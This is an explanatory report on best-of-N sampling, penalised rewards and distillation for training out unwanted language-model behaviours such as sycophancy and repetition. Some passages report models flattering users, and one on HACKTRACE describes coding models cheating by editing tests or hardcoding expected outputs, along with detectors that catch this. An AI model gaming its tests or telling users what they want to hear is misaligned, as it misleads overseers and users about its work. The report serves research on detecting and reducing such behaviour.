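# Best-of-N sampling and distillation for removing unwanted behaviours from language models

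## What the method is and where it came from

Best-of-N sampling with distillation is a method of training a language model to drop an unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, insults or endless repetition. The developer samples several responses to each prompt, scores them lower if they show the behaviour, and trains the model to reproduce the highest-scoring one. If the training works, the model produces on its first attempt the kind of response that previously had to be selected from several. Nobody has to write good responses by hand, but the model must sometimes produce one, and the scoring must identify it.

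In this report, best-of-N sampling refers only to the selection step, which means drawing N responses to one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Many papers use the term "rejection sampling", sometimes for selection alone and sometimes for selection and training together, so it helps to check whether a model was trained on the selected responses.

Sycophancy is a language model's habit of telling people what they want to hear. For example, a chatbot asked for feedback on a poem is more positive if the user adds "I really like the poem" and less positive if the user claims to dislike it. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) measured this by requesting feedback on each poem three times, once with each remark and once with neither, and having a second language model compare how positive the answers were. Ordinary training on human ratings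 can make sycophancy worse, perhaps because raters often prefer text that agrees with them, as Papadatos and Freedman suggest.

### The four steps

The first step, sampling, takes a list of prompts and the base model, which here means the model that generates the candidate responses, before the fine-tuning at the end of the procedure. It produces N responses per prompt. These differ because a language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another at random from a probability distribution. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current version November 2026) treats choosing the prompts as a separate stage and warns that the simplest option, reusing every prompt from an earlier round of fine-tuning, can cause overfitting. For the poem problem, some prompts should include the user's opinion, because otherwise the chatbot has no opinion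 to echo and the selection step has little difference between responses to use.

The scoring step gives each response a number, taking its prompt into account. Part of that number comes from a reward model, which learns from people's judgements to rate how good a response is. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labellers four continuations of a text at a time, asked them to pick the best, and trained a reward model to score that one above the other three. Such a score is a noisy estimate of what people prefer. On two of the tasks, even the researchers agreed on the best of four only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

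The other part comes from a detector, which looks only for the unwanted behaviour. A detector can be a rule that counts repeated phrases, a trained classifier, or another language model acting as judge. It can also be a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) instead of its text. Papadatos and Freedman used a probe, which gives sycophantic comments a positive score and their opposite a negative one. The two parts combine into a penalised reward:

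penalised reward = quality score − λ × behaviour score

The penalty weight λ sets how much the behaviour counts against quality. Here is an example, with invented numbers, for four comments on a poem that the user has just said they like.

| Comment | Quality | Sycophancy | Penalised reward, λ = 1 | Penalised reward, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gushing praise | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Warm, with one real criticism | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
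| Vague praise | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Curt and harsh | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The gushing comment scores highest on quality alone. When λ is 1, the warm but critical comment scores highest, which is presumably what the developer wanted. When λ is 3, the harsh comment scores highest, and a developer who trained on many comments selected this way might end up with a rude chatbot instead of a flattering one.

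The third step selects the highest-scoring response to each prompt. If all four comments flatter, a flattering comment still goes into the training set. Another method is to select the highest scores across all prompts. Lambert compares the two in an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Taking the best response per prompt gives every prompt one winner, while taking the five highest scores overall gives the third prompt two places and the fifth none. Prompts on which the model nearly always flatters will tend to have low penalised rewards throughout, so an overall ranking tends to discard the prompts where the model most needs correcting. A pass mark has a similar drawback. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a filter that gives a model up to five tries to produce a passing response and drops the prompt if none passes.

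The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on the prompts and their kept responses to produce a new model. At each position in a kept response, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more likely. SFT doesn't use the scores or the rejected responses, so nothing in the training data marks the measured comment on the poem as the least sycophantic of the four. The model is trained to write that comment, including its tone, length and phrasing, and anything it learns about flattery has to come from the comment itself.

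KL divergence also appears throughout the literature. It measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here usually how far the selected responses or the new model have moved from the base model. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from April 2022, gives a simple example. If one keeps sampling until a response passes some test, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the chance that a single response passes. The divergence is therefore log 2, or about 0.69 nats (natural-logarithm units), for a test that half of all responses pass, and about 4.6 nats for a test that one in a hundred passes.

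Developers track KL divergence from the base model because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Ziegler and colleagues trained their model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model directly to raise its reward. They subtracted a KL divergence penalty from the reward, partly to keep the model within the range where the reward model was valid and partly to keep its writing coherent. Best-of-N sampling needs no such penalty because the base model writes every candidate and the divergence grows only slowly with N.

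### Two uses of the word distillation

In the poem example, the model learns from its own best responses, so the teacher, which produces the training responses, and the student, which trains on them, are the same model. "Best-of-N distillation" usually refers to this arrangement. It aims to make one sample from the new model resemble the best of N samples from the old one. The simplest way to attempt this is plain SFT on the best responses, but there are more elaborate training objectives.

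Elsewhere, "distillation" usually implies two different models. Lambert defines its technical sense as training a smaller student model to match the probabilities a stronger teacher gives to all possible tokens, and its everyday sense as training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer can filter those outputs for unwanted behaviour just as they can filter a model's own.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes both training a separate student and something close to training a model on its own filtered responses. DeepSeek sampled and filtered responses from a partly trained version of its model and used them, with other data, to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which that version descended. It then used the same collection of about 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen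 and Llama families. When a model trains on its own selected responses, the training has to override an unwanted behaviour the model already has, whereas a separate student may never have had the behaviour but could learn it from the teacher.

### From human feedback to safety

"Rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, where it means sampling from a convenient distribution and discarding the draws that fail a test. In work on language models and human feedback, best-of-N was at first used partly for measurement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it to find out how far one could optimize against a reward model before the summaries got worse, with N as high as 2,048. The paper calls the technique inefficient, but it was attractive because it is simple. Choosing the highest-scoring sample depends only on the order of the scores, not on their scale.

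Best-of-N sampling also improved the answers of WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web. OpenAI reports that the version that picked the best of 64 answers outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts. Even with only four answers to choose from, human raters significantly preferred the results. Both improvements came from selecting answers at the time of use, without fine-tuning the model on the winners.

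*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports an early, large trial of best-of-N sampling for safety. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers to provoke Anthropic's models into saying harmful things, and collected 38,961 attempts across four types of model. One type used best-of-N, also called rejection sampling. It drew 16 responses from a language model whose prompt contained examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. A preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons, here largely of which response was less harmful) ranked the 16, and the attacker saw the two least harmful. This type was the hardest to attack at all three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, although at the largest size a model trained by reinforcement learning matched its harmlessness score. The score deserves some caution because the same sort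 of preference model both selected and graded the responses, but the attackers' own ratings of their success also favoured rejection sampling.

The responses tended to be harmless because they were evasive (for poems, the equivalent would be a chatbot that declines to judge poetry at all), and some were still harmful. In one conversation, the model answered a harmful question at first and began to object only as the requests got worse.

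Ganguli and colleagues write that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute during training and little afterwards, while the reverse is true of rejection sampling. A chatbot that writes sixteen comments on every poem and shows two has to generate fourteen that nobody reads. If the developer fine-tunes the model on the best samples, this extra sampling is needed only once, to produce the training set. Lambert lists Meta's Llama 2 chat models among the well-known users of rejection sampling and credits RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a 2023 paper, with setting out the procedure formally. Developers can also repeat the cycle, sampling each time from the newly trained model, which is called expert iteration. Lambert says the method is still among the most widely used and least documented in its field, with no canonical implementation and no agreed explanation of why it works so well.

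### Filtering in current training pipelines

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) calls rejection sampling with reward models a common component of modern post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes drawing four reasoning traces per question and using a language model to reject those that were incoherent, repetitive or took shortcuts. The developers then trained a fresh model on the roughly one million examples that passed this and other filters. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a smaller effort aimed mainly at repetition, also with four samples per prompt. The developers first switched off a guard that normally cuts repetitive output short, so that the samples would show the fault. They then filtered the samples with a set of rules, one of which allowed no more than 3 per cent of the eight-unit sequences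 in a clean response to be repeats. They found that reducing repetition further also suppressed the model's thinking, but their pipeline included training on pairs of good and bad responses, so the fine-tuning may not be the cause.

DeepSeek-R1 is a better-documented case. Its predecessor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone and tended to mix English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. DeepSeek addressed this at several points. During reinforcement learning, it added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. Later, it sampled multiple responses to each reasoning prompt, kept only the correct ones, and discarded chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other subjects before fine-tuning. The filter either kept or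 rejected each response, with no λ to trade language mixing off against quality, and DeepSeek could keep more than one response per prompt. Otherwise, this is the four-step procedure within a much longer pipeline.

It is hard to say whether the filter helped. *DeepSeek-R1* compares benchmark scores before and after the fine-tuning stage, but that stage also added new data on writing and software engineering, and none of the benchmarks measures language mixing. The experiment that isolates language mixing tests the language reward, not the filter. In a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency steadily worsened during reinforcement learning without the reward and stayed stable with it, though the reward made coding performance slightly worse. The model had started from data that DeepSeek had already filtered for mixed languages, but mixing still developed without the reward. This was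 one small model, with no comparison model trained on unfiltered data, so the result is at most a hint that the effect of clean training data may not last through later training.

Lambert suggests the missing comparison as an exercise for readers, who would fine-tune one copy of the model on the responses that the reward model selected and another on responses picked at random from the same samples. If the first copy does no better than the second, the selection didn't help, even if the fine-tuning did. The equivalent test of DeepSeek's filter would be to train a second copy without removing the mixed-language responses and compare how often each copy switches language.

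## How selecting the best of N changes the rate of a behaviour

Selection by itself can lower the rate of a behaviour, leave it unchanged or raise it. The effect depends on how often the base model shows the behaviour and how the reward ranks the responses that show it. A developer can measure both on a sample of responses to estimate the effect before fine-tuning.

### How selection reweights the responses

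Suppose a chatbot writes N comments on a poem and the highest-scoring one wins. Each comment has a reward quantile U, which is the chance that a fresh comment on the same poem scores no higher. For one particular comment to win, the chatbot has to write it in one of the N draws, and the other N − 1 draws all have to score lower, which has probability U^(N−1). The comment could appear in any of the N draws, so if no two draws tie,

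probability of winning = base probability × N × U^(N−1)

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) give the same expression in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They point out that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also reweights the base model's responses towards higher rewards, but does so differently.

With N = 8, the very best comment becomes eight times as likely as before, one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as likely, and one at the median becomes one-sixteenth as likely. Comments below about the 74th percentile become less likely, even those that are better than most of what the chatbot writes. With N = 32, this threshold rises to about the 89th percentile.

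The multiplier depends only on a response's rank, so a penalty weight, for example, has an effect only where it changes the order of the candidates. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this to study models that they can sample from but whose probabilities they can't see, as with many commercial models. They estimate how much selection favours a response by drawing more responses to the same prompt and counting how many score lower.

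One pool of samples is also enough to estimate the result for many values of N. OpenAI describes a method that considers every subset of N samples from the pool and weights each sample by how often it would win. A developer who has scored 100 comments on a poem and labelled each as flattering or not can work out the expected rate of flattery among the winners for any N up to 100.

### The cost in KL divergence

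The KL divergence between the winners and the base model is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the multiplier. That comes to log N plus N − 1 times the average of log U. Among winners, log U averages −1/N, so

KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the original model is 0.19 nats for N = 2, 1.20 for N = 8 and 2.50 for N = 32. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before performance on the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N sampling would need an N of around 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

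The best of N samples beats a single fresh sample N/(N + 1) of the time, as judged by the same reward. With N = 8, there are nine samples, each equally likely to score highest, and eight of them are in the best-of-N set, so best-of-N wins 8/9 of the time. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch show that this is very close to the highest win rate that any reweighting could achieve at the same KL divergence.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, analyse a procedure that keeps sampling until a response reaches a threshold. It does slightly worse on this measure than best-of-N. If 30 per cent of responses reach the threshold, the KL divergence is 1.20 nats, the same as for the best of eight, but the win rate is 85 per cent instead of 89. However, the procedure needs only 3.3 samples on average instead of eight.

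Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The best of N is good unless all N draws are bad, so a large N makes the good output almost certain. This at most doubles its probability, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.20 nats for N = 8 and keeps growing as N increases.

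The two figures differ because of ties. The formula counts every step up the ranking as a change in what the model writes, but choosing between two copies of the same answer changes nothing. A random choice between different answers with equal scores also leaves their relative likelihood unchanged. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the bound from the data processing inequality, which implies that merging outcomes can't increase the divergence between two distributions.

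The formula is nearly exact for long, varied text, where the model almost never writes the same response twice, but it overstates the divergence for short answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested prompts such as a question about the capital of France, the overstatement was clear even at an N of about 20.

Ties also make it possible to separate the divergence due to removing a behaviour from the divergence due to other effects of selection. Suppose that 30 per cent of comments flatter and that the reward is only a yes-or-no flag for flattery. However large N is, the divergence can't exceed log(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, because all clean comments tie and selection picks among them at random. If the reward also ranks the clean comments by quality, the divergence for the best of eight is 1.20 nats. About 0.85 nats of that comes from favouring some clean comments over others, perhaps for length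 or tone.

### When selection avoids the behaviour whenever it can

Suppose a response either shows the behaviour or doesn't, and let p be the behaviour's rate in the base model on a given prompt. In the best case, every response without the behaviour scores higher than every response with it. The selected response then shows the behaviour only if all N samples do, which has probability p^N if the samples are independent.

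| Base rate p | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 32 | N needed to get below 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.00007 | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.034 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 459 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no N is enough |

If the chatbot flatters in 30 per cent of its comments, perfect selection from eight samples almost eliminates flattery. At a rate of 99 per cent, the selected comment still flatters nearly three times out of four, even with 32 samples. Selection can only choose among comments the model already produces, so it works best on behaviours that are already intermittent. These figures don't show whether repeated rounds of selection and fine-tuning can gradually lower a high rate, because each round starts from a different model.

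p^N has to be calculated separately for each prompt, not from the model's average rate. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for the related problem of finding a correct answer among several attempts, by calculating the chance of success on each prompt and then averaging over prompts.

The rate that remains after selection can depend heavily on how the behaviour is spread across prompts. Suppose a chatbot flatters 30 per cent of the time overall. If the rate is 30 per cent on every poem, perfect selection from eight samples leaves 0.007 per cent. If the chatbot flatters 90 per cent of the time on a third of the poems and never on the others, the same selection leaves 14 per cent. If it always flatters on three poems in ten and never on the rest, selection leaves the full 30 per cent. Whenever the rate varies between prompts, p^N, where p is the average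 rate, underestimates the rate that remains.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* also suggests a way to tell why selection has fallen short. It compares the improvement from a real selector with the improvement from a perfect one on the same candidates. If a selector meant to reduce flattery achieves only a small share of the possible improvement, the reward is the likely problem, since clean comments were available and the selector didn't choose them. If it achieves nearly all of the possible improvement and the rate of flattery is still high, the candidates are the problem. More samples can then help on prompts where the model rarely writes a clean comment, but not on prompts where it never does.

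### When the reward favours the behaviour

The best case assumes that the reward puts every flattering comment below every clean one. An ordinary reward model may do the opposite, since it learns from people who often like agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition under which best-of-N sampling makes a behaviour more common. They take the multiplier from the best-of-N distribution and average it over the responses that show the behaviour:

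rate after selection = p × N × (average of U^(N−1) among responses with the behaviour)

The rate rises if the average of U^(N−1) is higher among responses with the behaviour than among the rest. The average across all responses is 1/N, so this is equivalent to the average among responses with the behaviour being above 1/N.

With N = 2, selection multiplies the rate of a behaviour by twice the average reward quantile of the samples that show it. Suppose that 30 per cent of comments flatter and that their average quantile is 0.6, slightly above the overall average of 0.5. The rate after selection is 0.3 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.36, so a reward that mildly favours flattery has raised its rate by a fifth.

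With larger N, the average quantile is no longer enough to determine the rate of flattery among winners. U^(N−1) is tiny except near the top of the ranking, so the rate depends mainly on how many of the highest-scoring comments flatter. The table below gives this rate for five invented rewards, all with a base rate of 30 per cent. The chance that the winner comes from between quantiles a and b is b^N − a^N.

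| Where the flattering comments rank | Best of 2 | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 30 per cent | 0.09 | 0.00007 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Evenly throughout | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Between the 45th and 75th percentiles | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Bottom 28 per cent and top 2 per cent | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Top 30 per cent | 0.51 | 0.94 | above 0.9999 |

The third row is the example with an average quantile of 0.6. Flattery becomes more common with two samples and nearly disappears with 32, because the flattering comments score fairly well but never extremely well. The fourth row is dangerous because a test with two or eight samples would look like a success. The reward ranks nearly all flattery at the bottom, but a few flattering comments score extremely well, and 32 samples have nearly an even chance of including one of them.

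Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says that they think it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under an instruction to agree with the user and 64 under an instruction to answer accurately and correct the user. They scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

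On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The share was similar across three reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. This measure is a proxy because it compares average rewards, while the exact condition compares averages of U^(N−1). The two comparisons can disagree, especially at large N. The instructions may also have changed other features of the responses besides agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have preferred the encouraging style of the agreeing responses, and they didn't control for length or strength of sentiment.

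The proxy predicted the effect of selection. The researchers divided the prompts by which group of responses had the higher average reward, then ran ordinary best-of-N sampling with a different model and no special instructions. As N grew, the share of winners that endorsed the user's mistake rose on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on prompts where correction did. The experiment involved no fine-tuning, and the reward included no penalty for sycophancy. The researchers also found that a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from, but it had not been trained on best-of-N winners.

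If a reward favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the others, the average rate of sycophancy may well fall even though it rises on that third. A developer would see this only by breaking the results down by prompt. The size of the change on each prompt also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the model's rate of sycophancy on that prompt before selection. This is largest when p is one half. If the model always or never agrees on a prompt, selection can't change the rate there, however biased the reward is.

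### When a larger N reverses the effect

Work on problems with checkable answers gives some idea of how often the fourth row of the table occurs. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats selection as a contest between the best correct answer and the best wrong one, and the same mathematics applies to clean and flattering comments. Going from one sample to two raises accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. At large N, the result depends on which group has more of the highest scores. These two conditions can favour different groups, so accuracy may rise and then fall as N grows, or fall and then rise.

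If both groups' scores follow bell curves, the rise and fall occurs when wrong answers score lower on average but vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

N = exp(d² / 2s²)

where d is the gap between the average scores and s is the difference between the standard deviations. With d = 1 and s = 0.5, the crossover comes at about 7 samples. With s = 0.25, it comes at about 3,000. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore make a large difference to the N that looks safe.

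Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, mostly with top-ranked public reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as N grew. Even where more samples keep helping, the failure rate can fall much more slowly than p^N. With bell-shaped scores, it falls roughly as a power of N instead of exponentially.

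Schweisthal and colleagues saw the same rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had 512 responses to each of 1,319 problems from each of three models, and used one reward model to select among them. The selected response's score kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then declined, so the decline was not visible in the scores alone.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found such declines to be rare. In public collections of responses covering several subjects, the only clear cases were in code generation, but the collections held only 32 responses per prompt, so they couldn't have revealed declines that appear only at larger N. In a separate test on mathematics, they found no clear decline when the reward models were given both question and answer. When one of the models was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was about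 6 percentage points lower at N = 256.

That limit applies to any test of selection. If a reward goes wrong only on the top one in a thousand responses, the fault changes the result by less than one percentage point at N = 8 but can change it by 63 points at N = 1,000. None of these three studies measured flattery or any other unwanted behaviour apart from wrong answers, so we can only guess how often a penalised reward would produce the same reversal. A developer can at least measure the rate of flattery among the top-ranked responses. At N = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1 per cent, so the rate there matters far more than the average score of a flattering comment.

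## Building a reward that penalises the behaviour

A penalty moves unwanted responses down the ranking before selection. In the formulas below, R is the quality score and S is the behaviour score from the detector.

### Ways to combine the two scores

The simplest formula is the subtraction used earlier:

score = R − λS

A very good response can then win despite some flattery. Subtraction also keeps rewarding lower values of S after the flattery has gone. In the earlier poem example, the harsh comment won at λ = 3 because its sycophancy score was negative, which raised its total. A developer can prevent this by counting only positive scores:

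score = R − λ × max(S, 0)

With λ still at 3, the warm but critical comment now scores 1.1 and the harsh one 0.6.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) penalises several behaviours at once by subtracting λ from the reward for each one that a judging model finds in a response. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) instead gives each feature of a response its own weight. It fits the weights to sets of synthetic responses whose correct ranking is known, so nobody has to choose a single λ by hand.

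A hard filter discards every response above a cut-off c and ranks the rest by quality:

score = R if S ≤ c; otherwise discard

In the poem example, a cut-off of 1 removes only the gushing comment, so the warm one is selected. A cut-off of 0 leaves only the harsh comment. If S is a yes-or-no flag, subtraction with a very large λ selects the same responses as a filter, except when every candidate shows the behaviour. In that case, subtraction keeps the best candidate and the filter keeps none. *T1* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, describes a method between the two, which gives a flat reward of −1 to any response with repetition, excessive length or garbled text, whatever its other merits.

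Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early rule that lets a safety score override a helpfulness score. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a high safety score is good:

score = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

score = helpfulness score, otherwise

On prompts tagged as risky, this rule ignores helpfulness, so an evasive answer can rank first. On other prompts, a response that fails the safety threshold scores less than 0.15 and ranks below any response that passes it with a helpfulness score above 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 per cent of the unsafe responses. On prompts not tagged as risky, the rule would rank the unsafe responses it missed by helpfulness, as if they were safe.

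Meta defined this combined score for reinforcement learning. *Llama 2* also describes fine-tuning on the best of several samples, Meta's only method of training on human feedback until the fourth of five rounds. For that method, the paper says only that Meta scored the samples with the best reward model available at the time.

OpenAI multiplied the two scores in the safety training that it built into GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the formula as

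score = helpfulness × safety

with both scores again between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe response scores zero however helpful it is. The formula has no λ, but it still fixes a rate of exchange, since halving the safety score costs exactly as much as halving the helpfulness score. If every candidate has a safety score of zero, they all tie, and best-of-N sampling would choose among them at random. OpenAI used the product in reinforcement learning. It had also used a hard filter earlier in training, when a judging model with access to the written safety policy removed unsafe answers from the fine-tuning data.

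### Rules, judging models and probes

Rule-based detectors take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they catch only what their author anticipated. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors of cheating by a coding model, which could pass its tests by editing them or by writing the expected outputs directly into its program. Each detector's score was how often it rated a cheating attempt above an honest one on the same problem, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple classifier using 15 hand-chosen features of the code's structure scored 0.988 when the model could edit the tests. When the tests were read-only, so that any cheating had to be in the program itself, its score fell to 0.500. Adding features for detecting copied inputs and outputs raised this to 0.973.

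Judging models can detect behaviours that are hard to express as a rule, but their accuracy depends heavily on the model and the question. Mu and colleagues split their safety policy into narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a refusal contains judgemental language, because they found that language models answered these more accurately than broad ones. On 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, average accuracy rose from 44 per cent with the smallest judging model to 94 per cent with the largest.

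A probe can need much less compute because it reuses numbers that a model has already computed. The best single probe of this kind that Jiang and colleagues tested scored 0.987 and took about 3 milliseconds per response. Probes that needed an extra run of the model scored slightly higher, between 0.990 and 0.998, but took about ten times as long. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers asked to spot cheating scored 0.785 and took about 36 milliseconds. That comparison favours the probes, which had learned from about 133,000 labelled examples while the judging model had none. Combining the probes that needed no extra run with the features of the finished code gave 0.997, so a developer may not need to choose only one kind of detector.

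*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a judging model for selecting answers in best-of-N sampling. Gemma-3-12B-IT tried to retract or correct false claims in its own answers. The researchers sampled up to 256 attempts per claim, without further fine-tuning the model, and selected one using either probes on the model's activations or its own ratings from 1 to 10. At N = 256, selection by probe succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than selection by rating.

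The same researchers later used the probes as a reward in reinforcement learning. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. But the probes were trained on labels from Gemini, just as Jiang and colleagues got most of their labels from GPT-5.4. A probe trained this way is a cheaper approximation of the judging model and can inherit its mistakes.

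Labels also determine which behaviour a probe learns to detect. Suppose a coding model deletes one failing test but still fails another. Jiang and colleagues count this as cheating because training should discourage the attempt. When they trained detectors only on successful cheating, the detectors scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts on problems with editable tests, compared with 0.96 or more for detectors trained on all attempts.

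### The linear-probe study

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had a similar problem when defining sycophancy. A probe trained only on matters of opinion learned to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They therefore added film reviews whose tone the user had judged, and labelled the chatbot's answer as sycophantic only if both it and the user were wrong. With open-ended questions and feedback on poems, the dataset had 398 examples, and they used 80 per cent of these for training.

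The probe is a single layer that reads the reward model's activations, so the same model produces both R and the activations used to compute S. For open-ended answers, the probe's input is the average activation across the whole response. The researchers trained a probe on each layer of the reward model and chose layer 16, where accuracy on held-out examples was 94 per cent.

To set λ, they generated 32 comments on each poem in a calibration set without telling the chatbot the user's opinion, then measured the standard deviations of R and S across each poem's comments. They chose λ so that, on average, the standard deviation of λS was 0.75 times that of R. If R had a standard deviation of 2 and S of 3, for example, λ would be 0.5. This makes the penalty strong enough to change many rankings, but quality still has more influence. The method assumes that the spreads are similar when the user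 states an opinion.

The test used OpenChat-3.5, an open chat model, to write comments on 300 poems. The researchers selected the best of up to 32 comments, once with the plain reward from a 13-billion-parameter reward model called UltraRM and once with the penalised reward. They measured sycophancy by the positivity gap, which is the share of poems on which the chatbot was more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user gave no opinion, minus the share on which it was more positive when the user disliked the poem than when the user gave no opinion. The gap is about zero for a chatbot that ignores the user's opinion and 100 percentage points for one that always follows it.

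As N increased, the gap rose under the plain reward and fell under the penalised one. GPT-4 judged which of two comments was more positive. In a check on 20 poems, it changed its verdict 17.5 per cent of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the comments, so they asked for each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

They also tested a smaller reward model, Starling-RM, on 100 poems. The plain reward already reduced sycophancy as N grew, and the penalty reduced it further. The researchers suggest that Starling-RM may have learned a weaker preference for agreement because its training comparisons came from a language model instead of people. It may also have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy. Developers therefore need to compare a penalised reward with the plain one to tell whether the penalty caused a fall in sycophancy.

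Papadatos and Freedman tested selection but did not fine-tune on the selected comments. They left the effect on quality to future work. The positivity gap doesn't measure quality, because a chatbot that gave every poem the same lukewarm comment would have a gap of zero. The test also resembled the probe's training data, which included feedback on other poems.

Four other studies used reinforcement learning to train models on penalised rewards or probe scores. Two used probes (Jiang and colleagues; Prasad and colleagues) and two used judging models (Baldo and colleagues; Mu and colleagues). They show that training on such scores can change how a model behaves, but none of them fine-tuned a model on best-of-N winners. Prasad and colleagues report a 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations (false claims presented as fact), but that figure includes the effects of a monitor, corrections inserted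 into the text and selection from 32 attempts. The trained model alone accounts for 10 percentage points of the reduction.

Some rewards work without a detector. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had a model answer each true-or-false question several times and predict how the whole set of answers would split. The reward favoured accurate predictions, as well as answers that were more common than predicted. Reinforcement learning reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure from the user from 23 per cent to 4 per cent. The method doesn't need known correct answers or human ratings, but its reward depends on comparing short, fixed answers, so it is hard to apply to comments on poems.

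### How large the penalty weight must be

If R and S tend to rise together, a small penalty may only slow the increase in the behaviour. Suppose that, across responses to one prompt, R and S are jointly normal with standard deviations σ_R and σ_S and correlation ρ. The penalised reward is then also normal, with standard deviation

σ_T = √(σ_R² + λ²σ_S² − 2λρσ_Rσ_S)

On average, the best of N responses has a penalised reward M_N × σ_T above the mean, where M_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. M_N is 1.42 for N = 8 and 2.07 for N = 32. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper bound of √(2 log N) for M_N, so extra samples increase it slowly.

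To find the average change in S, multiply M_N by the correlation between S and the penalised reward. The same step works for R. In standard deviations of each score,

change in S = M_N × (ρσ_R − λσ_S) / σ_T

change in R = M_N × (σ_R − λρσ_S) / σ_T

Selection therefore lowers S only when λσ_S is greater than ρσ_R. This threshold doesn't depend on N. A larger N magnifies the change in either direction, so more samples raise S further when the penalty is too weak.

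The table shows the results for N = 32 when both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.3.

| Penalty weight λ | Average change in S | Average gain in R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.62 | 2.07 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.97 |
| 0.75 | −0.88 | 1.52 |
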